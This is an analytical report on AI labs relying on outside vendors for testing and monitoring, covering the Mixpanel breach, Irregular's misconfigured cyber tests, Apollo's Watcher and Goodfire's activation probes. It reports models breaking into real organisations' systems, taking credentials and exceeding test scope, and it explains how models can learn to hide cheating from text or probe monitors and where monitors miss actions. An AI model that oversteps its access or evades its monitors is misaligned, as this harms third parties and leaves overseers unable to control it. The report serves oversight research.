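Mixpanel recorded how people used the website where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported customer data. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) traces the breach to a fraudulent text message. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected data until November 25. OpenAI informed the public the next day.

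OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the attacker may have taken:

- names and email addresses on developer accounts
- approximate locations, taken from the browser
- the operating system and browser each person used
- the websites that had referred people to the page
- user and organisation ID numbers

The attacker did not get any chats, requests to the models, usage data, passwords, access keys, payment details or government IDs. OpenAI first said the breach affected users of its developer service. In December it added that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent in help requests or logged in to the developer site.

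OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its services, ended the contract, extended its security reviews to other suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them. This was a firm response, since the leaked data was fairly ordinary and the main danger was convincing phishing emails. OpenAI's own systems had not failed, but the company still had to notify its users, answer their questions and correct its first account.

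A monitoring vendor that hosted its own software would hold far more valuable material than Mixpanel had. It would have the transcripts and records of which behaviours the monitor had flagged and which it had let through. If the vendor took 16 days to send the lab the affected data, as Mixpanel did, the attacker would have the transcripts for more than two weeks before the lab knew exactly what they contained.

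The lab can avoid this kind of leak by running the vendor's software on its own machines, but then it has to trust the vendor's code. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* describes how attackers compromised a widely used open-source package, and the attack reached the keys OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Computers use these signatures to check that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had signed malicious software with its certificates, but it had to sign all its apps again, and Mac users had to update theirs by June 12, 2026.

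A compromised update to a monitor could do more damage, since the monitor reads what agents do and may be able to stop them. The lab could inspect each update before installing it and block the monitor from sending anything to the internet. Those precautions would slow down changes to the monitor, and labs value their own monitors because they can change them quickly. Building in-house does not remove the risk either, because a lab's own monitor almost certainly depends on packages like TanStack, which was not a vendor with a contract.

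### Irregular

Irregular tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* describes it as a Tel Aviv company, formerly called Pattern Labs, whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Investors valued it at a reported $450 million in September 2025.

Many of Irregular's tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a simulated machine to find hidden information. Labs often switch off some safeguards for these tests to see what the model can do without them. This is reasonably safe only if the model cannot reach real systems. In 2026, a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment left internet access open, and models from four labs broke into real systems.

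| Lab | When the break-ins happened | What its models reached | How the lab found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 onwards | Three organisations | It reviewed its own transcripts in July |
| Google | May 2026 | Three companies | Irregular told it in late July |
| OpenAI | Not published | One website | Irregular told it on July 29 |
| Meta | Not published | One company | Irregular told it |

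Irregular was involved in all three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to the break-ins. In four of those runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company instead, and took passwords and other credentials. It also got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and continued after identifying the system as real. In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, but it is unclear whether Irregular was involved.

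Meta and Anthropic described Irregular's role differently. A Meta spokesperson quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) called the cause "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It acknowledged that either company could have checked the internet connections before the tests or read the logs during them, and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's version seems fairer, since a lab that supplies a model with reduced safeguards has good reason to check where the model will run.

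Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported its case in September. According to the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google saw no need for a public disclosure because Gemini had found or guessed credentials for websites it took to be part of the test, had stopped in all three cases, and had done no damage. Google did make sure that the three companies knew. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google's Heather Adkins says the company worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it had fixed all known issues weeks earlier.

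The Irish Times also connects Irregular with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI (2026) states that the break-in and Irregular's test were separate, and the technical details support this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through an unknown vulnerability, whereas in Irregular's test the connection was already open.

Whatever Irregular's share of the fault, the public heard that an AI model from Meta or Google had hacked a company, and most people had probably never heard of Irregular. If a licensed monitor missed something serious, the lab using it should likewise expect public attention to fall on the lab rather than the vendor, and it would have to explain why it had trusted someone else's software.

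One error at Irregular also affected four labs at once. If four labs each build a test environment with an independent 5% chance of a serious fault, the chance that all four have one is 0.05^4, or 1 in 160,000. If they all use one supplier's environment with the same 5% chance of a fault, the chance that all four are affected is 5%. The expected number of labs affected is 0.2 in both cases, but a fault in the shared environment affects every lab at once. The same would be true of a monitor that several labs licensed, and a model that learned to evade it at one lab might be able to evade it at the others. But a shared supplier can also pass on a warning quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar one two days later.

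OpenAI responded on August 4 by announcing that it would review its handling of outside cyber tests over the following weeks. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies riskier tests, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring and when to stop a test, and establish a clearer procedure for reporting incidents. Anthropic also promised more rigorous checks on its vendors.

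A second incident in OpenAI's announcement shows why monitoring belongs on that list. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, started a cyber test on July 25 with internet access deliberately enabled. Models went beyond the permitted scope 19 times, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, it reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Monitoring network traffic therefore caught this kind of behaviour in three days, whereas Anthropic's first break-in, in April, went unnoticed for three months because the transcripts were unread. The comparison is a little generous to the institute, which knew that the internet was open and was running its test just after the news about Hugging Face. Outside test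 environments may be an easier market for a monitoring vendor than the labs' own systems, because the lab already shares its model with an outsider there and the tasks contain few of its secrets.

### How well the comparisons fit

Neptune had the kind of access that a training monitor would need, at least to metrics, but the problems its software showed, such as faulty gradients, were not deliberately hidden. A misaligned model might try to avoid a monitor, which is why Anthropic keeps its monitors' weak points out of its public reports. The value of a tracker like Neptune's is also much easier to see than a monitor's. Researchers look at the charts every day and would soon complain if they were wrong, while a monitor that misses rare attacks can seem to be working perfectly for months.

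Web analytics is a poorer comparison, though Mixpanel is a fair guide to how a supplier's weak security reaches its customers. OpenAI could remove Mixpanel almost at once because web analytics matters so little to a lab's core work, but a lab would find it harder to drop a monitoring vendor before a replacement was ready. A breach at a monitoring vendor would also do more harm, because transcripts are much more sensitive than the Mixpanel data.

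OpenAI and Anthropic both said they wanted to continue working with Irregular, even though its error let their models attack real organisations. They may have been more forgiving than OpenAI was with Mixpanel because they shared some of the blame, or because few companies can build the kind of tests Irregular does. Irregular also offers an independent assessment, which a lab cannot produce for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic could more easily drop a monitoring vendor after an error, since they already have their own monitors.

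The evaluation contracts probably make monitoring look more dangerous than it is. Irregular supplied the environment in which the models acted, and the open connection gave them a way out. An offline monitor gives them no such opening, and it usually fails by missing something or raising a false alarm. If it runs on the lab's machines, has no internet connection and cannot change anything, there is no close equivalent to the Mixpanel breach or the Irregular misconfiguration. The lab could still lose the supplier to a rival, as Neptune's customers did, or receive a compromised update. A blocking monitor would be riskier because it must be able to interrupt the lab's work.

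## Watcher, a monitor sold by Apollo Research

Apollo Research sells Watcher, a monitor for coding agents, to companies that use such agents. One part can block an action before it runs, and another reviews sessions afterwards. Apollo designed Watcher for deployed agents, so at a lab it would cover internal deployment rather than training. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced the product in February and announced a partnership with Tailscale, a networking company whose gateway collects agents' logs.

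### How Watcher checks an action

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both let other software attach hooks, which are small programs that run at set points in a session. Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical guide for customers, lists these points. One is when the agent attempts a tool call, such as running a command or editing a file. The hook holds the call while Watcher decides what to do with it.

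Watcher first applies fixed rules, which match patterns in the command or the file path. About 60 come with the product, and customers can add more. Some allow harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, and others block commands, such as downloading a script from the internet and running it immediately. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, the rules settle 55% of the actions in Apollo's own traffic. A small, fast language model, tuned to err on the side of caution, scores the rest. It passes about 6% of all actions to a larger model, which makes the final decision. The larger model reads more of the transcript, along with the small model's assessment and the engineer's recent decisions in that session.

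Both models give scores from 1 to 10. Apollo defines severity as the loss of control that an action would cause or reveal, so an action can score highly before it has done any damage.

| Score | Examples | Apollo's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Running tests; installing a well-known package | Never block |
| 4–6 | Reading a credentials file without needing it; breaking colleagues' builds until someone reverts the change | Block under strict settings |
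| 7–8 | Overwriting a shared branch of the code; starting an unmonitored sub-agent with broad permissions | Block even under permissive settings |
| 9–10 | Exposing passwords; sending money; leaking the private codebase | Always block |

Watcher allows any action that scores below a threshold, which is 6 by default. When an action scores at or above the threshold, Watcher either refuses it and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try another way, or refers it to the engineer. In one of Apollo's sample configurations, commands that score from 4 to 7 go to the engineer, and Watcher refuses those that score 8 or more.

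If an agent finds a stray password and uses it to log in to an unrelated database, Watcher would probably let it read the password. By default, Watcher allows read-only actions without scoring them, and reading credentials without a reason scores only 5 if nothing else looks suspicious. This is a sensible compromise, because scoring every file an agent opens would slow the work down, but it means that protecting the database depends on Watcher blocking the login command.

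Some failures only become visible over many actions, such as an agent drifting from its task or reporting that a fix works without having tested it. Watcher's trailing monitors look for these by periodically reading a stretch of the session in the background. If their scores are high enough, Watcher can add a suggestion to the agent's context to steer it back. A web dashboard, Analyzer, gathers sessions from the whole organisation. Security staff can use it to see which kinds of failure are becoming more common, open the transcript of a flagged session and receive alerts on Slack. Of Watcher's parts, Analyzer most resembles the offline monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic, though the customer has to supply the reviewers.

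### Who sees the transcripts

If Apollo hosts Watcher, the hooks run on the developer's computer, but scoring runs on Apollo's servers, which also store the sessions. Apollo hosts the free version described in Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*. If a customer hosts Watcher, the scoring software, database and Analyzer run on the customer's own systems, and the transcripts go there instead of to Apollo.

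Self-hosting alone does not keep transcripts inside the company, because Watcher's default graders are models from other companies. Apollo Research tells self-hosting customers that they need Anthropic and Google access keys for the default graders. The newer defaults in the Watcher Live announcement are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for the first score and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for the final decision. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to agree to those settings, because OpenAI would send Anthropic about 6% of its agents' actions, with much of the surrounding transcript, and Anthropic would send OpenAI nearly half of its own agents' actions.

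Apollo can connect an enterprise customer's own models instead. That would solve the confidentiality problem, but a lab that used its own model as the grader would lose the benefit of a differently trained one. A lab could keep its logs private and still use a differently trained grader by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model would probably be less accurate. Apollo's claim at the launch that sensitive logs "never leave your control" is therefore true only when the grading models are local too.

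### What Apollo's figures measure

Apollo Research advertises that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly flags under 1% of benign tool calls. It says Watcher adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time the agent takes. A cheaper version, Lite, catches 88% and adds 1–3% to the cost, but it is slower.

Apollo makes these claims about its own product and cites no outside test of them. The detection figure comes from 1,965 tool calls in 900 sessions. Apollo took real coding sessions, some its own and some from the SWE-chat dataset, and inserted failures of a chosen type and severity. It counts scores of 8 to 10 as high severity and 1 to 3 as benign, so the headline figures leave out the scores in between, where the judgements are hardest. Apollo measured cost and delay separately, on 7,500 tool calls from its own recent work.

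Watcher caught every failure of severity 9 or 10 in the test, so all its misses were 8s. An 8 is still serious. Apollo gives that score to starting an unmonitored sub-agent with broad permissions, and something close to that happened before the deletion of the cluster jobs at Anthropic.

The detection rate may well be lower in practice, because Apollo compared models, thresholds and instructions on these same evaluations and kept the best combination. It describes no separate set of attacks held back for a final test. Labelling errors could also inflate the measured rate. A research scientist scored more than 100 attack steps by hand, and Apollo then used models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to label thousands more. If Opus 4.8 and Watcher's Opus 4.7 both underrate the same kind of action, the results will not show a miss.

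A monitor's miss rate can vary a lot with the choice of test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode, the company's own blocking monitor for Claude Code, missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user allowed. The two sets contain different kinds of behaviour, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate on such cases could be between about 9% and 30%. Still, a lab would be unwise to assume that a score of 93% on inserted failures would carry over to real ones.

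The default version of Watcher blocked no benign calls in the test, which is a better false-positive result than Apollo advertises in its slogan. But zero errors in *n* trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If all 1,965 calls had been benign, that upper limit would be 0.15%, and it is higher because only some of them were.

### False positives at a lab's scale

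Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once. Suppose that each one makes 60 benign tool calls an hour, which is an assumption and not a measured figure. The lab's monitor would then check 1.8 million benign calls an hour, and with a false positive rate *f* it would raise

30,000 × 60 × *f*

false flags an hour. The table also assumes that a person needs ten minutes to review a flag, and that one false flag does not make another more likely.

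| False positive rate | False flags an hour | Reviewers needed on duty | Average time between false flags for one agent | Chance of at least one in an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,000 | 3,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 99% |
| 0.4% | 7,200 | 1,200 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 85% |
| 0.1% | 1,800 | 300 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 38% |

The top row uses the limit Apollo advertises. The middle row uses the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The bottom row is closest to what Apollo reports from daily use, where Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000, including correct blocks. A lab's traffic might produce more false flags than that, because its staff deliberately run models in strange situations to test them.

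Even at 0.1%, a lab could not realistically have people review every flag. The false alarms alone would require 300 reviewers on duty day and night, which means about 1,260 employees working 40-hour weeks. A lab that used Watcher for offline review would therefore need further filters behind it, as Anthropic has behind its own monitors.

People who see mostly false alarms also stop looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped the dangerous command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and testers in an artificial environment may be less careful than engineers working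 on their own code, but these caveats are unlikely to account for so large a gap. Security teams have the same problem. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, and report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

Automatic blocking needs fewer people, because the agent can often find another way after a refusal. In auto mode, a wrong block usually leads to just one retry, and the user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI, in which the company's monitor denied seven of 10,000 actions. The agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. If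 the same proportions held for 1,800 blocks an hour, people would have to deal with about 770 of them. Seven cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that blocking would still create considerable work for engineers.

Agents also have to wait for the verdicts. If the lab's traffic split the way Apollo's does, the small model would have to produce about 225 scores a second and the large one 30. An extra 3–5% in cost would equal the cost of running another 900 to 1,500 agents. A lab could probably afford that, but it would compare the price with that of its existing monitor.

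### Auto mode and Codex auto-review

Both labs sell coding agents with blocking monitors included, so Apollo is competing with its potential customers. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and stopped charging those customers for the extra computation. Auto mode is also the default for all Claude Code use inside Anthropic. It allows actions that cannot change anything and file edits within the project. A classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision on every other action, and reasons at more length only about those it first flagged.

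OpenAI's auto-review checks fewer actions. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without approval, and a second Codex agent reviews each request to act outside it. In the snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions took place inside the sandbox and needed no review. By the end of April, most of the tokens used by the Codex desktop app within OpenAI came from sessions with auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not protect against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions, and that it does not cover what happens inside the sandbox.

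Apollo Research presents Watcher as a layer on top of these features, not a replacement, and is working with the teams behind them. Watcher applies the same rules to Claude Code and Codex, gives security staff central control and shows them every session in one place. These functions are useful to a bank whose developers use both agents. OpenAI and Anthropic need them less, because each mostly runs its own agent and can change the agent's code.

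Apollo also recommends mixing models from different companies, so that the monitor does not share the agent's blind spots. In its experience, GPT models are too suspicious as monitors, while Claude models can be too trusting of their own reasoning.

A lab would have to retest Apollo's settings on its own models, because Apollo and Anthropic disagree about what a monitor should read. Apollo found that its monitors did worse when it removed the agent's own messages from the transcript. Anthropic removes them so that an agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something, and it found that restoring them along with the tools' outputs made auto mode worse at catching overreach. Both results may be correct, since the companies used different models and tests.

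### Who uses Watcher

Apollo Research claims that Watcher monitors trillions of agent tokens a month for fast-growing companies that build agents and for multinational enterprises. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, a recruitment post, describes Watcher as "deployed across many organizations". Neither the claim nor the post names a customer. If the claim is true, the volume is comparable with the trillion tokens a week that a monitor might have to process to read all the traffic on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. Apollo could then reasonably argue that Watcher can handle a lab's workload.

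Web and news searches found no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic runs Watcher on its own agents, but a confidential contract would not show up in such searches.

A lab can trust Apollo's research, and even hire Apollo to test its models, without giving Apollo's software access to its internal agents. Apollo's publicity can make this easy to miss. Its home page quotes two senior people at OpenAI, Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki, but they are praising its research on scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Future Tools' *Watcher*, a directory entry, describes the product as built on research "trusted by" OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

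### Selling monitors and assessing labs

Apollo also tests the labs' monitors and models. It ran pilot tests of auto mode for Anthropic and of auto-review for OpenAI, and in November OpenAI gave it access to internal monitoring systems for a four-month assessment, as thezvi reports. Apollo therefore has a commercial interest in the systems it judges. If it hoped to sell Watcher to a lab, it might judge the lab's models too leniently. It might also judge the lab's monitor too harshly, since a poor result would make Watcher more attractive. What it learned about the monitor's weaknesses could help it improve Watcher, even if nobody at Apollo intended to misuse the information.

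There are good arguments for doing both. People who attack monitors learn how to build better ones, and *The case for AGI safety products* argues that profitable tools, including those for the labs' own safety teams, can speed up safety work. Apollo Research (2026) gave similar reasons in January when it changed from a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated mission. It expected more demand for its work than a nonprofit could meet, and raised money from investors to build products.

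Apollo has stated several safeguards. The product team is a separate arm of the company. Apollo reserves two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds one, and the other will exist only once the board has grown to six. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) adds that Apollo does not accept pay that depends on the result of its work and, outside evaluation contracts, does not accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation do not take part in evaluating it.

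Apollo published those rules three months before it launched Watcher, and none of them covers selling a product to a lab it assesses. A software licence is neither a grant nor an investment, so the second rule seems to allow such a sale. The rule about staff does not address the conflict of interest either, because an employee who owned shares in Apollo would gain from a sale to OpenAI without owning any stake in OpenAI. Separating the product team is more useful, but Apollo does not say in these documents whether this stops confidential findings about a lab's monitor from reaching the people who build Watcher.

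Other evaluators have proposed a stricter standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of them argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. OpenAI asks only that assessors disclose their conflicts, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Under the stricter standard, Apollo could not sell OpenAI a large Watcher licence and assess it at the same time. Apollo might well prefer to keep the assessment, because it announced in October that it was moving away from outside tests of monitors to concentrate on embedded evaluations.

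## Goodfire's platform inside OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire is the closest known case of a frontier lab using a vendor's monitoring tool in training. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model while it computes an answer. Unlike Apollo's Watcher, which reads what an agent writes and does, Goodfire's platform reads activations, the most sensitive signal a lab could show a supplier.

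### What OpenAI and Goodfire agreed

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, lists Goodfire as one of four outside groups due to work inside the company. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse the models' internals using Goodfire's platform. Their main task is to monitor training runs, find the causes of faults and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions.

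IT之家, drawing on Goodfire's announcement, reports that the researchers will have access to internal signals from training and describes the work as "model forensics". Goodfire will search the model's computations for known risks and unusual behaviour, including problems that conventional monitoring might miss.

Goodfire calls its access "deep", and Mother Jones complains in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the word could mean anything. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the complaint is fair. "Deep" access could mean that Goodfire receives activations from OpenAI's largest run while it is under way, and can warn OpenAI in time to stop it. It could also mean that Goodfire receives a few saved checkpoints, feeds them prompts and studies the results weeks later, which would be useful research but not runtime monitoring. OpenAI's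 general list of what assessors may see doesn't show which kind of access Goodfire has, because the company says it grants access "based on what each evaluation needs" (quoted in ITPro).

The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. None of the quoted terms lets Goodfire stop or change a run. OpenAI's protocols for the four assessments provide for a secure, on-site environment, so Goodfire's staff probably operate the platform on OpenAI's machines.

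OpenAI's terms for Goodfire don't specify a length, while Apollo's assessment will last four months and Transluce's six weeks. The emphasis on visiting researchers and their findings suggests a research project more than a permanent installation. OpenAI has not announced a monitor that would stay in regular service and keep raising flags after the researchers leave. It is also unclear who pays. OpenAI would be an ordinary customer if it paid a licence fee, but a free pilot would show only that it was willing to try the software.

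Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He is glad OpenAI is getting the help but doubts that it amounts to an independent assessment. Goodfire intends to publish what it learns as the work progresses, but a company that hopes to sell its platform has more reason to publicise the faults it found than those it missed or those that would embarrass its customer.

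If Mowshowitz is right, the agreement provides less public oversight but is better evidence that labs will use vendors, because helping a lab's own researchers debug a training run is much the same service that a monitoring vendor would want to sell.

### How a probe reads activations

A probe built by difference in means scores each activation by how far it points in the direction that separates bad examples from good ones. A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer computes only three numbers for each token, and that they average (2, 5, 1) when the model is cheating and (2, 1, 3) when it is not. Subtracting gives the direction

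*w* = (0, 4, −2).

The average cheating activation then scores 4 × 5 − 2 × 1 = 18, and the average honest one scores 4 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −2. The midpoint, 8, is a natural first threshold. A new activation of (3, 4, 1) scores 14, so the probe flags it. The first number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both groups.

A real session has many thousands of tokens, and the probe has to combine their scores into one verdict. Using the highest score risks false alarms. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmless spike, a session of 100,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of at least one. Averaging over a stretch of text reduces the effect of isolated spikes, but it can also hide misbehaviour that lasts only a few words.

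The probe adds little computation because the model has already done most of it. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a second model with 10 billion parameters would use about 20 billion operations per token. A probe on a layer 10,000 numbers wide uses about 20,000, a millionth as many. The podcast Latent Space, introducing an episode with two Goodfire staff, describes the company's probes as adding almost no delay.

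Beyond those operations, someone has to collect examples of the behaviour, label them, and check that the probe detects cheating and not something that merely accompanies it. If most of the cheating examples involved software tests, for instance, the probe might flag any session in which the model ran a test. Moving and storing activations is also expensive if researchers want to examine them later.

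Price is probably not OpenAI's main reason for working with Goodfire, because OpenAI already has a language model read transcripts from its frontier reinforcement learning runs.

A more plausible reason is to find what the transcripts leave out. A model can cheat without writing down that it intends to, and OpenAI found in 2025 that models punished for expressing such intentions learned to hide them. If a model's activations still differ when it cheats, a probe could catch cases that a reader of the text would miss. A probe's high score comes without an explanation, while a language model can point to the suspicious command, so a lab could use both, running the probe first.

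A probe can find only the behaviour its builders had in mind. Sparse autoencoders, another of Goodfire's methods, are better suited to surprises. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of parts,

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …,

where each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present, and nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one token. Researchers work out what a direction represents by reading the passages in which it is strong. During training, they could look for directions that grow stronger from one checkpoint to the next, even if nobody had thought to build a probe for them. The weakness is that the label is an interpretation. A direction that seems to represent deception may really respond to stories about deception.

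### Why the vendor has to come inside

Developers who use a model over the internet normally get only its text output, not the activations they would need to run a probe.

A probe also works only on the model it was built for. Numbers at the same position in two models' layers have no particular relation to each other, so a direction found in an open model would be meaningless in one of OpenAI's. Training also changes a model's weights, so a probe fitted to an early checkpoint may be unreliable on a later one. Apollo can send every customer the same rules and grading instructions with some adjustment, but Goodfire has to supply a method that someone with access to the model must use to fit and test each probe.

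OpenAI's staff could run Goodfire's software on their own machines without showing any activations to outsiders. This arrangement would be the most attractive to a lab worried about secrets, and the clearest example of a lab adopting a vendor's tool. OpenAI has instead let in Goodfire's researchers, perhaps because the software still depends heavily on people who know how to use it.

Goodfire has been turning its research into products. Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes Ember, then Goodfire's main platform, as a way to read a model's internal features and change them directly. The newer Silico is for inspecting models during training, which is closer to the task at OpenAI. OpenAI refers only to "the Goodfire platform", so it is not certain which of these tools the researchers will use.

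### Tests on open models

Much of Goodfire's published work uses models that anyone can download, so it can study their internals without a lab's permission. In January 2025, for example, Goodfire released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models.

In October 2026, Goodfire tested its monitoring on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. News summaries give two pairs of results, 94% with 8.7% and 93% with 5.5%, which appear to be detection rates with false positive rates. If so, the pairs could come from one detector at two settings, the second of which detects one percentage point less but raises over a third fewer false alarms. They could also come from different probes or different sets of sessions, so neither pair is safe to quote as the performance of Goodfire's product. Apollo's 93% for Watcher is not comparable because it comes from a different kind of test.

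If the reading is right, the table gives the share of flags that would be genuine.

| Share of sessions that are bad | Genuine flags at 94% and 8.7% | Genuine flags at 93% and 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 65% |
| 1% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Serious misbehaviour in internal deployment is presumably rare, so there a probe this noisy could serve only as a first filter. Training is more forgiving. A badly designed task can lead a model to cheat in a large share of its attempts, and the lab often wants to know whether cheating is increasing more than whether one particular attempt was dishonest. If *q* is the share of attempts that the probe flags, *d* its detection rate and *f* its false positive rate, the lab can estimate the true share of cheating as

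*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If *d* is 94% and *f* is 8.7%, a rise in flags from 10% to 20% of attempts would mean that cheating had risen from about 1.5% to 13%. A lab could act on that without a person reading every flag. The estimate assumes that *d* and *f* stay constant, but they may change as the model does during the run. The lab would need to keep checking the probe against attempts that people had labelled.

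A project with Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that develops the open Olmo models, did more than raise flags. It dealt with post-training, the later stages in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. One common method uses preference examples, which pair two answers to the same request and mark one as better. The model learns to favour answers like the marked one. As a side effect, if the preferred answers tend to be the more obliging ones, the model may also become more willing to help with dangerous requests.

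According to Ai2's September 2026 account, Goodfire predicted changes in behaviour before a full training run, traced a decline in safety to individual preference examples, and tested targeted changes meant to reverse the decline while keeping the improvements elsewhere. This could be more useful to a lab than an alarm that a run has gone wrong, because researchers can remove or correct the examples responsible.

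The result may not carry over easily to OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs. Ai2 publishes its post-training data and code, so Goodfire could trace a fault to its source. At OpenAI it would need the training data as well as the activations, and some of that data is among the company's most valuable secrets. In reinforcement learning the model also produces its own attempts, so a fault may come from a flawed grader or a leaked answer key, and deleting a few examples would not fix it.

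### Training on the monitor's signal

The main objection to lowering a model's reward whenever a probe detects cheating is that the model can avoid the penalty by cheating in ways the probe does not detect.

A small example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that 70% of a model's attempts at a task are honest and 30% are dishonest, and that the probe catches 90% of the dishonest ones. Honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time because the task is hard. Dishonest attempts always succeed, but get no reward when caught. If each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to its average reward, the shares change as follows.

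| Round of training | Honest | Cheating that the probe catches | Cheating that the probe misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| 1 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| 2 | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| 3 | 16% | 0% | 84% |

After one round the probe catches nothing, and the lab might conclude that it has solved the problem. By the third round most attempts are dishonest and the probe is useless. The model in this example doesn't need to know that the probe exists, because training favours whatever earns the most reward, which here is undetected cheating.

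Real training moves in much smaller steps than this example. The example also ignores that punishing the cheating the probe catches may discourage the cheating it misses, if the model treats the two as similar. The result also depends on how difficult the task is. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, undetected cheating would still be below 6% after three rounds. The pressure to evade a monitor is therefore strongest on tasks the model can rarely do honestly, which are common at the frontier.

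OpenAI's experiment with penalised thoughts is evidence for the objection, but it concerned text. With activations, the risk depends largely on how the lab uses the score. In the example above, the score only changes the reward. A lab could instead make the score part of the quantity that training directly minimises, so that every update pushes the activations away from the direction *w*. That is riskier, because the model could learn to represent the same plan in a different direction and keep behaving as before.

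One precaution is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model as it reads the trained model's output. Training never alters the copy, so the trained model can change the probe's result only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. But the copy's activations carry no information about the trained model's internal reasoning beyond what appears in the text, so the lab loses some of the benefit of examining the model's internals.

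Goodfire argues that developers should use a model's internals in training because the usual methods give them too little control. In Latent Space, it says that developers choose the data and then hope the model learns the right behaviour without unwanted habits. Goodfire wants them to be able to read and edit what a model is learning, and eventually to use interpretability during training itself. As evidence that this can work, it reports that training informed by interpretability halved one language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

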